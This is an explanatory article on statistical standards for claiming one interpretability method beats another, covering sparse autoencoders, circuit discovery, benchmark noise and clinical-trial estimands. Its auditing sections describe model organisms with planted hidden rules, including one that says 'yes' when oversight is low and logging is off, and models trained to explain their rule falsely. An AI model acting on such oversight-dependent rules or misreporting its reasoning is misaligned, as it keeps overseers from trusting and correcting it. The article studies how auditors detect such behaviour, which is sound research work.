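# Statistical standards for claiming one interpretability method beats another

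## Interpretability methods, their scores and the statistics used to compare them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how it represents information. Engineers choose a network's design and training data, but training sets its parameters, often billions of them, and nobody can tell how the network works just by reading them. An interpretability method is a procedure that produces an explanation, which might be a list of concepts that one layer encodes or a diagram of the components that carry out a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn interpretable features, through many studies of linguistic information in networks between 2016 and 2019, to the tools that by mid-2024 extracted features from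 language models with billions of parameters.

Papers that introduce a new interpretability method often report that it beats older ones. This claim requires a score that tracks the quality of an explanation and an argument that the difference between two scores is not due to chance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) complain in *MIB* that researchers often make these comparisons with improvised evaluations whose results may not generalise.

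### Five kinds of method

Most of the methods work on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next as it processes an input. A language model produces one list per layer for each token (a word or part of a word).

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list $h$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder adds up one direction for each active feature to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the basic design, training minimises

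$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label. In a small model of children's stories, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily. In a larger SAE on the same model, the corresponding feature went silent on "Lily", because a new Lily-only feature had taken over that case. Researchers call this fault feature absorption. They describe an SAE's sparsity by its L0, the average number of features active per token.

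Circuit discovery is the search for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. The most studied example concerns sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should finish with "Mary". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on an altered sentence, copies one component's activation from that run into the original run, and measures how much the prediction changes. Patching every connection this way takes one run per connection. Attribution patching takes less compute because it uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. The connections with the largest effects make up the proposed circuit.

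A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a labelled property, such as whether a review is favourable, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Difference-in-means, an even simpler technique, averages the activations on texts that express a concept, subtracts the average on texts that do not, and treats the resulting vector as the concept's direction.

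Steering uses such a direction to change the model's output. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to its activations, replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha w$. One example concept in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering succeeds here if the model brings the bridge into its answer while still answering the question. Too large an $\alpha$ makes the answer worse. In *AxBench*, responses fitted the user's instruction less and less well as the steering grew stronger.

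Other tools help an auditor search a model for undisclosed behaviour. Researchers test them on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer yes or no by a hidden rule over ten input fields. One illustrative rule gives "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk exceeds 70. A tool might score how strongly each field pushes the answer towards yes or no, and a second language model then uses those scores to guess the rule.

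### Scores that stand in for a correct explanation

Interpretability methods can't be scored against known correct answers on an ordinary language model. Nobody can label the features the model really uses, as people label photographs to test an image classifier, because finding those features is the problem the methods exist to solve. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) admit in *SAEBench*, the post announcing the evaluation suite of that name, that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

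An SAE's training loss is not an adequate measure either. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, only one active at a time, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything.

Researchers can build models for which they already know at least part of the correct explanation. Mueller and colleagues trained one that implements a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, and Bussmann and colleagues generated toy data from known features. The planted rules in *Pando* serve the same purpose, but Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store those rules internally as decision trees. Researchers therefore know which inputs drive the decision in these models, but not the mechanism. It is uncertain how far results on such models apply to ordinary ones, so most comparisons use proxies, which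 are scores that should be high if the explanation is good.

For circuits the usual proxy is faithfulness. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the altered sentence. Then

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "circuit" means the model with everything outside the circuit patched, and "nothing" means the model with every component patched. A value of 1 says that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use this number for two different purposes, and they split it in two. One score is the area under $f$ as the circuit grows, which rewards finding the parts that help performance. The other is the area between $f$ and 1, which rewards matching the model, faults included. A circuit that leaves out harmful components can push $f$ above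 1, and the first score counts that as a gain while the second counts it as an error.

SAEBench contains eight metrics for SAEs. The ones that come up most often work as follows.

Sparse probing picks the $k$ features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a probe on those features alone. The suite has 35 yes-or-no tasks covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. High accuracy with $k=1$ means a single feature corresponds closely to the concept. According to PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark* page, a variant called sae-probes packages the tasks from the paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) so that they run on any SAE in a common format.

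Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on deliberately biased data. The training texts contain only male professors and female nurses, so the probe learns gender along with profession. The evaluator sets the features most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on balanced data. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and a probe trained directly on profession reaches 0.90, the score is 0.5.

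Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The evaluator removes the features tied to one class and compares the damage to that class's probe with the average damage to the other classes' probes. A high score means each class has features of its own.

RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from an earlier benchmark, tests whether an edit changes only the attribute it targets. The evaluator copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages success at making the intended change with success at leaving other attributes unchanged.

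The autointerpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when that feature is active. One language model call writes the description from example texts. A second call uses the description to predict which of fourteen new texts activate the feature. Ten of these texts are random, and four are chosen because the feature is active on them. The score is the accuracy of the predictions, averaged over 1,000 features.

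The remaining metrics measure absorption, the damage to the model's predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and the removal of hazardous biology knowledge. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that several of the scores also change when an evaluator repeats the same test on the same SAE with a new random seed.

### Statistics on one small set of scores

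Suppose two methods, A and B, each produce a probe for five datasets. The accuracies below are invented.

| Dataset | Method A | Method B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Standard error | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.007 |

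The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their mean. One calculates it by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of scores and taking the square root. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, here $\sqrt{5}$. It estimates how much the mean would vary if one repeatedly drew five fresh datasets of the same kind.

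A 95% confidence interval extends a multiple of the standard error on either side of the mean. With five scores the multiplier is 2.78, and it falls towards 1.96 as the number of scores grows. For method A the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90. The 95% is the share of intervals built this way that would contain the true mean over many repetitions, provided the scores are independent and their distribution is roughly bell-shaped.

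A t-test divides a difference between means by its standard error and converts the ratio, $t$, into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good on average. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when $p$ is below 0.05. The two-sample t-test treats the ten scores as two unrelated groups. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{0.037^2+0.036^2}=0.051$, so $t=0.39$ and $p=0.71$, and the test gives no evidence of a difference.

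But the scores are paired by dataset. Dataset 1 is hard for both methods and dataset 5 is easy for both, and this shared variation has nothing to do with which method is better. The paired t-test removes it by using only the differences in the last column. Their mean has a standard error of 0.007, so $t=2.83$ and $p=0.047$, with a confidence interval for B's advantage from 0.0004 to 0.04. The same ten scores now narrowly favour B, but the result is fragile. If B had scored 0.89 on the last dataset instead of 0.90, $p$ would have been 0.10.

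The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. It draws five differences at random from the last column, allowing repeats, takes their mean, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those means is an approximate confidence interval. Five values allow only 3,125 ordered draws, so the middle 95% can be calculated exactly, and it runs from 0.008 to 0.032. This is narrower than the paired interval, and too narrow, because the simple bootstrap understates uncertainty in very small samples. The bootstrap works better with larger samples, and it is useful for scores, such as medians or ratios, that have no convenient formula for a confidence interval.

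Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. If B's true advantage were 0.02 and the differences varied as they do here, a paired t-test would reach significance only about 57% of the time with five datasets, and more than 80% of the time with eight. A non-significant result from a test with low power is therefore poor evidence that two methods are equal. Calculations on these ten numbers also cannot account for variation that the numbers do not contain. If A and B each involved training one SAE, the interval does not reflect how much a second SAE's score might have differed.

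### Five published comparisons

Two of the five papers below compare SAEs with each other, and three set SAEs against other methods.

| Paper | What it compares | Models | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, *SAEBench* | Over 200 SAEs of seven designs, on eight metrics | Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with released SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as well | Better reconstruction does not reliably bring better results elsewhere; Matryoshka SAEs lead on separating concepts |
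| Bussmann and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs | A new nested SAE against six earlier designs | Gemma-2-2B, after a toy model and a four-layer story model | Far less absorption for slightly worse reconstruction |
| Mueller and colleagues, *MIB* | Circuit discovery methods; ways of locating a variable inside a model | Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small and a model with a known circuit | Attribution and mask-learning methods find the best circuits; SAE features do no better than plain neurons |
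| Wu and colleagues, *AxBench* | Detecting and steering 500 concepts, with prompting and finetuning as baselines | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | Prompting steers best; simple supervised methods detect best; SAEs are not competitive |
| Zhong and colleagues, *Pando* | Tools for predicting the decisions of a model with a hidden rule | 720 finetuned copies of Gemma-2-2B | Gradient methods add 3 to 5 points of accuracy when models do not explain themselves honestly; SAEs and circuit tracing add nothing reliable |

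A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The early features have to stay general because they cannot rely on specialised features later in the list. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design called BatchTopK, but the share of variance explained was 70%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. SAEBench reaches the same conclusion on a wider set of metrics, but it is not an independent confirmation because the two papers share authors, a model layer and a set of baseline SAEs.

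SAEs do less well in comparisons with other kinds of method. One track of *MIB* tests how well methods find the directions in a layer that carry a variable, such as a city's continent. The test swaps in the variable's value from another input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Distributed alignment search learns its directions using the correct variable as supervision. On Gemma-2, averaged over layers, its features passed 75% of the time, compared with 66% for a learned selection of plain neurons and 64% for a learned selection of SAE features. Mueller and colleagues do not find the first result surprising, since only distributed alignment search learned its features with supervision.

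On the circuit track, the best method overall was a refinement of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs. For the Mary-and-John task in Qwen-2.5, the area between $f$ and 1 was 0.02 for this method, 0.15 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.72 for random circuits. But on the one model with a known circuit, some other methods identified the true connections better.

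*AxBench* measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores above a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. Difference-in-means averaged 0.942, probes 0.940 and the paper's own method, ReFT-r1, 0.938. A paired t-test found no significant difference among the three. SAEs averaged 0.695. For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Prompting averaged 0.894, difference-in-means 0.239 and SAEs 0.165, a ranking that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly contest in *Steering LLMs?*. *AxBench* attributes some of the SAEs' poor performance to shallow feature labels. All three of these papers also used ready-made SAEs from one public collection, Gemma Scope, for their Gemma models, so their agreement is weaker evidence about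 SAEs in general than three independent results would be.

*Pando* addresses the possibility that, when a model will reveal its rule if asked, a tool that appears to help is only an indirect way of asking. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely and some to give no explanation. Every auditing agent saw the same ten example decisions, and most also received the output of one tool. For models trained without explanations, the examples alone gave 75.0% accuracy on new cases (90% confidence interval ±2.3 points). Adding relevance patching, the best gradient method, gave 79.7% (±2.1), while SAE features gave 74.9% and circuit tracing 73.3%. For models trained to explain themselves truthfully, prompting them to complete "yes, because" or "no, because" gave 81.8%, more than any tool.

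## What the claim that one method beats another asserts

A researcher might sum up the absorption rates above as "Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs". That sentence could be about two particular trained SAEs, two training recipes, the two recipes after equal tuning, or how the recipes will compare on a language model that nobody has tried yet, and each reading needs different evidence.

### Four claims in one sentence

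| What the sentence may mean | What stays the same | What varies | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| This trained SAE scores higher than that one | Both SAEs, the language model, the layer, the metric | Evaluation seed, sample of test texts | Scoring |
| This recipe scores higher on average | The language model, the layer, the metric, each recipe's settings | The above, plus the training seed | Training and scoring |
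| This recipe wins after equal tuning | The language model, the layer, the metric, the tuning budget | The above, plus the settings that tuning selects | The search for settings, training and scoring |
| This recipe wins on new models or tasks | The recipes and the rule for tuning them | The above, plus the language model or the task | The whole comparison, on several models or tasks |

Repeating a quick step, such as scoring an SAE, can't replace repeating a slow one, such as training it. Suppose three training runs of recipe A give SAEs that score 0.78, 0.80 and 0.85, while three runs of recipe B all give 0.82. A researcher who trained only the 0.85 SAE could score it a thousand times and correctly conclude that it beats B's SAE, even though recipe A is worse on average, at 0.81.

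The relevant claim depends on the reader's purpose. Someone choosing between two SAEs to download needs only a comparison of those two. Someone about to train an SAE needs a comparison of training recipes, usually with each one tuned, since a default setting may suit one recipe better than the other. An auditor with a newly released model needs evidence that the advantage carries over to models outside the comparison.

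### Average difference and probability of outperforming

The target quantity is the exact difference that a comparison tries to estimate. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the scores that the two methods get in one fresh repetition of whatever the claim requires repeating. Two natural targets are

$$D=\mathbb{E}[S_A-S_B]\quad\text{and}\quad P=\Pr(S_A>S_B)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_A=S_B).$$

$D$ is the average difference over unlimited repetitions. $P$ is the probability that A outscores B, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 means that neither method is more likely to outscore the other.

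$D$ and $P$ can favour different recipes. Suppose recipe B scores 0.80 on every training seed, while recipe A scores 0.81 on nine seeds out of ten and 0.51 on the tenth, where its training collapses. A's average is 0.78, so $D=-0.02$, which favours B, but $P=0.9$, which favours A. Someone who can recognise a collapsed run and train again should probably choose A, but anyone who will train one SAE and rely on it without checking has reason to prefer B.

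$D$ and $P$ measure different things even when they agree on the winner. If both recipes' scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, an average advantage of 0.01 gives $P=0.64$. With a standard deviation of 0.005, the same advantage gives $P=0.92$. If the noise were small enough, an advantage of only 0.001 would give $P=0.99$, but few users would care about a difference that small. A comparison therefore also needs a smallest difference that matters, fixed in advance, below which a user would not care which method won.

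The definition of $P$ must also specify what the two scores share, such as a dataset. In the earlier five-dataset example, B beat A on four and tied on one, which gives B a probability of 0.9 when both methods are scored on the same dataset. If each method is instead scored on its own randomly drawn dataset, B wins only 60% of the time, because differences in difficulty between datasets often outweigh the difference between the methods.

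### Estimands in clinical trials

Drug regulators have a standard framework for specifying the quantity a trial aims to estimate, which they call the estimand. The International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns drug regulation across countries, endorsed the framework in 2019, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued it as guidance in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). An estimand specifies the treatments, the population, the variable measured on each patient and the summary that compares the groups. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping the drug, starting another one or dying. These events occur after treatment begins and either change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing.

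Each part has a counterpart in a comparison of interpretability methods.

| Part of the estimand | In a drug trial | In a method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | A drug and its alternative, with any background therapy | Two methods, with their settings, training data and compute |
| Population | The patients the question is about | The language models, layers and tasks the claim is about |
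| Variable | The outcome for each patient | The metric, including its prompts and any judging model |
| Summary | For example, a difference in means | $D$ or $P$ |
| Intercurrent events | Stopping treatment, extra medication, death | A collapsed training run, an SAE with mostly inactive features, incoherent text under steering |

Researchers who compare methods seldom think of the last row as part of the question, yet it can decide the answer. FDA describes five strategies, and the collapsed run above shows how they differ:

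- A treatment policy strategy uses the score whatever happened. The 0.51 stays in, and A loses by 0.02.
- A hypothetical strategy uses the score the run would have had without the collapse. If that is 0.81, A wins by 0.01.
- A composite strategy builds the event into the outcome, for instance by counting every collapsed run as a failure and comparing the shares of usable SAEs.
- A while-on-treatment strategy uses measurements from before the event, such as the score of the last checkpoint before the collapse.
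- A principal stratum strategy restricts the population to cases in which the event would not occur, here the configurations where both recipes would train successfully.

Deleting each method's failed runs is not a principal stratum strategy. FDA warns that the patients who have an event on one treatment are often different from those who have it on the other, so comparing the remaining patients mixes the effect of treatment with differences between people. Similarly, if recipe A collapses mostly on difficult layers, deleting its failures means A is scored mostly on easy layers while B is scored on all of them. When a score is lost because a computer crashed, FDA's approach is to treat it as missing data, which is a problem for the analysis and not for the definition of the question.

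The framework also sets the order of work. The objective determines the estimand, which then determines the design and the method of analysis. A comparison reverses this order if it starts from whichever SAEs are available for download, averages their scores and ends with a conclusion about recipes. After the main analysis, a sensitivity analysis keeps the same estimand and checks whether the result holds if the main analysis's assumptions are wrong. Replacing absorption with sparse probing is therefore not a sensitivity analysis, because it changes the variable and therefore the question.

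### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A new method that doesn't score higher may still be worth having if it performs about as well and uses fewer resources. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) distinguishes three claims by where the 95% confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) lies. Let $\delta$ be a margin chosen in advance.

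- Superiority requires the whole interval to lie above 0.
- Non-inferiority requires it to lie above $-\delta$, so the new method may be slightly worse but not by more than the margin.
- Equivalence requires it to lie between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

For a method comparison, the margin $\delta$ should be the smallest difference that matters. Under the original E9 guideline, which FDA published in 1998, the margin should also be smaller than the advantage the established drug showed in earlier superiority trials. The same reasoning applies to interpretability methods. If an established SAE beats a random baseline by 0.05, a margin of 0.05 would let a method no better than random pass as "no worse" than the SAE.

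Under the same guideline, it is inappropriate to conclude equivalence from a non-significant test. In the five-dataset example, the two-sample t-test, which ignored the pairing, gave $p=0.71$, but the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from −0.10 to 0.14, so B could be much worse than A or much better. The paired interval runs from 0.0004 to 0.04. With an equivalence margin of 0.05, B is both superior and equivalent to A, meaning that it is better by an amount too small to matter. With a margin of 0.02, B is still superior, but the data do not establish equivalence.

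In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues find that SAE features and circuit tracing add nothing reliable, and this claim needs the same care. For models trained without explanations, SAE features scored 0.1 points below the examples alone, and each score had a 90% interval of ±2.3 points. If the two scores were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −3.4 to +3.2 points, which includes a gain as large as the plain gradient method's, roughly 3 points. A claim of equivalence needs an interval on the paired differences, which would probably be narrower because the agents saw the same models and the same queries. Circuit tracing is not obviously a tie either. *Pando* describes these tools as within about one point of the examples alone, but circuit tracing scored 1.7 points lower on models without explanations and 2.3 points lower on models with truthful ones.

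A narrow interval around zero can still mislead if the test could not have detected a difference. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect a difference "assay sensitivity". An insensitive trial makes treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of a false claim of equivalence but not of superiority. The scientifically ideal remedy is to add a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug fails to beat the placebo, its tie with the new drug is little evidence that the two are equally effective. The counterpart in interpretability is a null baseline, a version of the method or model known to lack what the researcher is looking for. Including a method that performs poorly also helps. In *AxBench*, three methods detected concepts about equally well, but SAEs scored much lower, which shows that the test could at least detect a large gap.

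### The Model Organism Lottery

Comparisons of auditing tools usually rely on model organisms, and whoever builds one must choose how to train the behaviour in. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much that choice affects the results. They built 61 models from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each had one of three harmless habits: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

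The study used seven training techniques. Transcript distillation trains on example conversations that display the habit. Synthetic document finetuning trains on invented articles, advertisements and other texts that reflect it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and pushes the model towards the answer with the habit. Each of these three methods is applied to a finished model in two versions, one with the habit data alone and one with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, which makes six techniques. The seventh, integrated DPO, mixes the habit data into a full stage of ordinary preference training, where it makes up less than 2.5% of the data. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

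A habit may be easier to detect simply because the model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until models with the same habit showed it at similar rates on held-out prompts. For OLMo, the rates were 23–31% for cakes, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. On unrelated prompts, the habit appeared in at most 1% of responses. The main results exclude the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, because a language model could often guess the habit of the OLMo versions from ordinary output, without any interpretability technique.

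Four techniques then tried to reveal the habit, in the main tests by comparing a model's activations with those of a reference model that lacked it:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. A second model, which did not know the habit, tried to name it from the descriptions.
- Activation steering added the average difference in activations while the model wrote, and an investigator model guessed the habit from the altered text.
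- The logit lens translated the difference into words from the model's vocabulary. Its score was the total probability on words related to the habit.
- The Jacobian lens did the same after correcting for changes in representation between layers.

Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs on the Gemma models, but only one of twelve models scored above the noise on their main SAE metric, so they dropped SAEs from the main comparison.

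Models that displayed a habit about equally often varied widely in how easily an interpretability technique revealed it. The ranking of the training techniques also changed with the habit, the interpretability technique and sometimes the base model. It could even change between layers of the same models. In the last layer of the OLMo submarine models, transcript distillation on the habit data alone gave a logit lens score of 0.687, the highest of the five training techniques. One layer earlier, the same model scored 0.003, the lowest of the five, although a value that small may be noise.

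Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on how hard a habit was to find, although researchers often assume it makes the search harder. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Generating new training data for the submarine habit generally made it harder to find and changed the ordering of the training techniques again.

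Two patterns did hold. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score, or close to it, for activation oracles and steering with every habit and both base models, though not for the logit lens on Italian food. The second pattern came from 96 further models, most of which learned a habit by imitating the outputs of one of the 61. Oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in the models that learned this way, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. Reshuffling the training data changed little, but Szablewski and colleagues ran that check only on the cake habit, which the techniques rarely detected anyway, so scores had little room to change.

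### Claims that rest on one test model

*The Model Organism Lottery* ranks ways of training a test model. It scores interpretability techniques on different scales, so it does not rank them or show that the better of two techniques changes from one model to another. Its results still bear on such rankings. If technique X beat technique Y by the same amount on every model, the same models would be easy or hard for both. Szablewski and colleagues found that this is often not the case, which suggests that the gap between techniques depends on how the test model was trained. The gap may change in size without changing sign, but testing on one model cannot show whether the sign changes too.

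In *Pando*, the ranking of methods changed with how the models were trained. The "yes, because" prompt was the best approach on models trained to explain themselves truthfully. Among the approaches that used a language model to infer the rule, it ranked third on models trained without explanations and last, with 73.1%, on models trained to give false ones. Gradient methods did better than the examples alone under all three kinds of training.

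A result on one model organism is evidence about that organism. Szablewski and colleagues ran 240 investigator calls per model to score the activation oracles. This makes each model's score fairly precise, but the 240 calls count as one observation for a claim about models in general. They recommend that benchmarks vary both the behaviour and how it is trained in, match how strongly the models express it, and give no weight to any single model's result on its own. They tested models with about a billion parameters and harmless habits, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

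Clinical researchers face the same problem in trials run at several hospitals, a design chosen partly so that the findings apply more widely. The FDA advises them to examine whether a positive effect differs between centres. If the effect changes direction without explanation, more trials may be needed to predict it reliably. The FDA also cautions that the test for such differences usually has low power, so a non-significant result does not show that the effect is uniform. Mixed-effects models can estimate both the average gap between interpretability methods and how much it varies, provided there are enough test models.

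### Which other models a finding covers

Testing a method on several models doesn't establish which other models the results apply to. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that interpretability has no settled answer to this question. Psychologists study a sample of people to learn about a population, whereas interpretability researchers study particular models, each with its own architecture, initial parameters and training data, and rarely specify the population of models they want to draw conclusions about.

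Trott adds that "the same mechanism" can mean several things. Two models may have components that perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A finding may carry over from one model to another in some of these respects but not others.

To test this, Trott looked for attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens, that attend to the immediately preceding token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine seeds of each. These are seeds for training the language model, not an SAE. The heads appeared at almost the same time in every model, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their location varied more. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 on some seeds and layer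 4 on others. A claim that a circuit discovery method "finds the head in layer 3" could therefore fail on another seed of the same model, while a claim about when the head forms would hold. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models rely on them, and chose a simple component that was likely to appear in every model.

One objection is that most models come with only one seed and no intermediate checkpoints, so nobody can check whether findings generalise. Trott replies that the problem is even worse, because the available models reflect commercial and research interests and so are not a representative sample of possible models. The question still matters, even though it is hard to answer. Researchers can use open model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and a study need not examine every kind of correspondence.

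This reply justifies more research, but it does not support a general claim made without the evidence. A researcher with one language model can still make a narrower claim, and the objection is weaker than it seems for many method comparisons. Training several SAEs on one model requires no extra seeds of the model, so a shortage of language models does not justify comparing recipes on a single SAE each. Model organisms also take fairly little compute. Szablewski and colleagues finetuned an already trained model in about half an hour on one A100 graphics processor, and they estimate that their whole project used about 250 processor-hours.

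## Variation between random seeds

Programs that train or score neural networks make many random choices, and a random seed is the number that determines them. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the training seed sets the initial weights and often the order of the training texts. The evaluation seed determines which texts the evaluator samples and how a probe's weights are initialized. Changing either seed usually changes the score, even though the method and its settings stay the same.

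One can write a score as

$$\text{score}=\mu+T+C+E,$$

where $\mu$ is the recipe's average over unlimited repetitions, $T$ is the luck of one training run, $C$ is the luck of the checkpoint (the point in training at which the researcher saves the SAE), and $E$ is the luck of one scoring. Rescoring a saved SAE changes only $E$. Retraining changes all three. A claim about two trained SAEs has to rule out only $E$ as the explanation, and a claim about recipes has to rule out all three.

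Using a single seed for every source of randomness hides these distinctions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed set both the initial weights and the data samples used in training and evaluation, and the paper calls its training robust because runs on two seeds gave similar results. Two runs are too few to estimate spread well. If they give an estimated standard deviation $s$, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about $0.45s$ to $32s$. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) has a cleaner design, in which seeds 1 to 5 determine the trained SAEs and separate sampling seeds fix every random draw in a measurement.

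### Rescoring one SAE five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin ran SAEBench evaluations five times each on one Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 features and reads layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the evaluation seed changed between runs, so any spread in the scores is evaluation noise. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column gives the smallest gap between two single-run scores that this noise would rarely produce. In the metric names, "top-10" means the evaluator removed ten features.

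| Metric | CV | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.2% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
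| RAVEL, intended change only | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP top-500 | 2.8% | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR top-10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The CV shows how noisy a metric is relative to its size, but it's a poor guide to which gaps are reliable. TPP top-500 and the first half of RAVEL have the same CV, yet a gap on RAVEL must be nearly twice as large to be reliable. TPP's CVs are very high at small settings (39% at top-10) partly because the scores are close to zero.

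RAVEL's overall score varies much less between seeds than either of the two rates it averages. The standard deviation is 0.019 for the success rate of intended changes and 0.018 for the rate of leaving other attributes alone, but only 0.001 for their average. That can happen only if a seed that raises one rate lowers the other by almost the same amount. Results in a paper that reports only one of the rates will therefore vary more between seeds.

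Chanin repeated the exercise on three more SAEs, for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Probing and autointerpretability were again steady, and SCR and TPP were again noisy. The paper says the standard deviation differs between SAEs by up to about twofold, but its tables show that for SCR top-500 it was 0.007 on the Llama SAE and 0.060 on the GPT-2 SAE. On the GPT-2 SAE, two single scores would have to differ by 0.24 to be distinguishable, which is more than the average score of 0.22. Anyone using a noisy metric should therefore measure the noise on their own SAEs instead of borrowing a threshold from the table.

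### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose an evaluator scores SAE A and SAE B once each. If the two scores have independent evaluation noise, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly, chance alone would produce a difference larger than $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma=2.77\sigma$ in either direction only 5% of the time.

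Nobody knows $\sigma$ exactly. Chanin estimated it from five scores, which leaves four degrees of freedom (the number of scores minus one). With so few, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from $0.6s$ to $2.9s$. The t-distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,\,4}\times s\times\sqrt2=2.776\times1.414\times s\approx3.93s.$$

For sparse probing with one feature, $s$ is 0.009 and the threshold is 0.035. A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs on that metric is therefore well within evaluation noise, while the same gap on sae-probes would be several times the sae-probes threshold.

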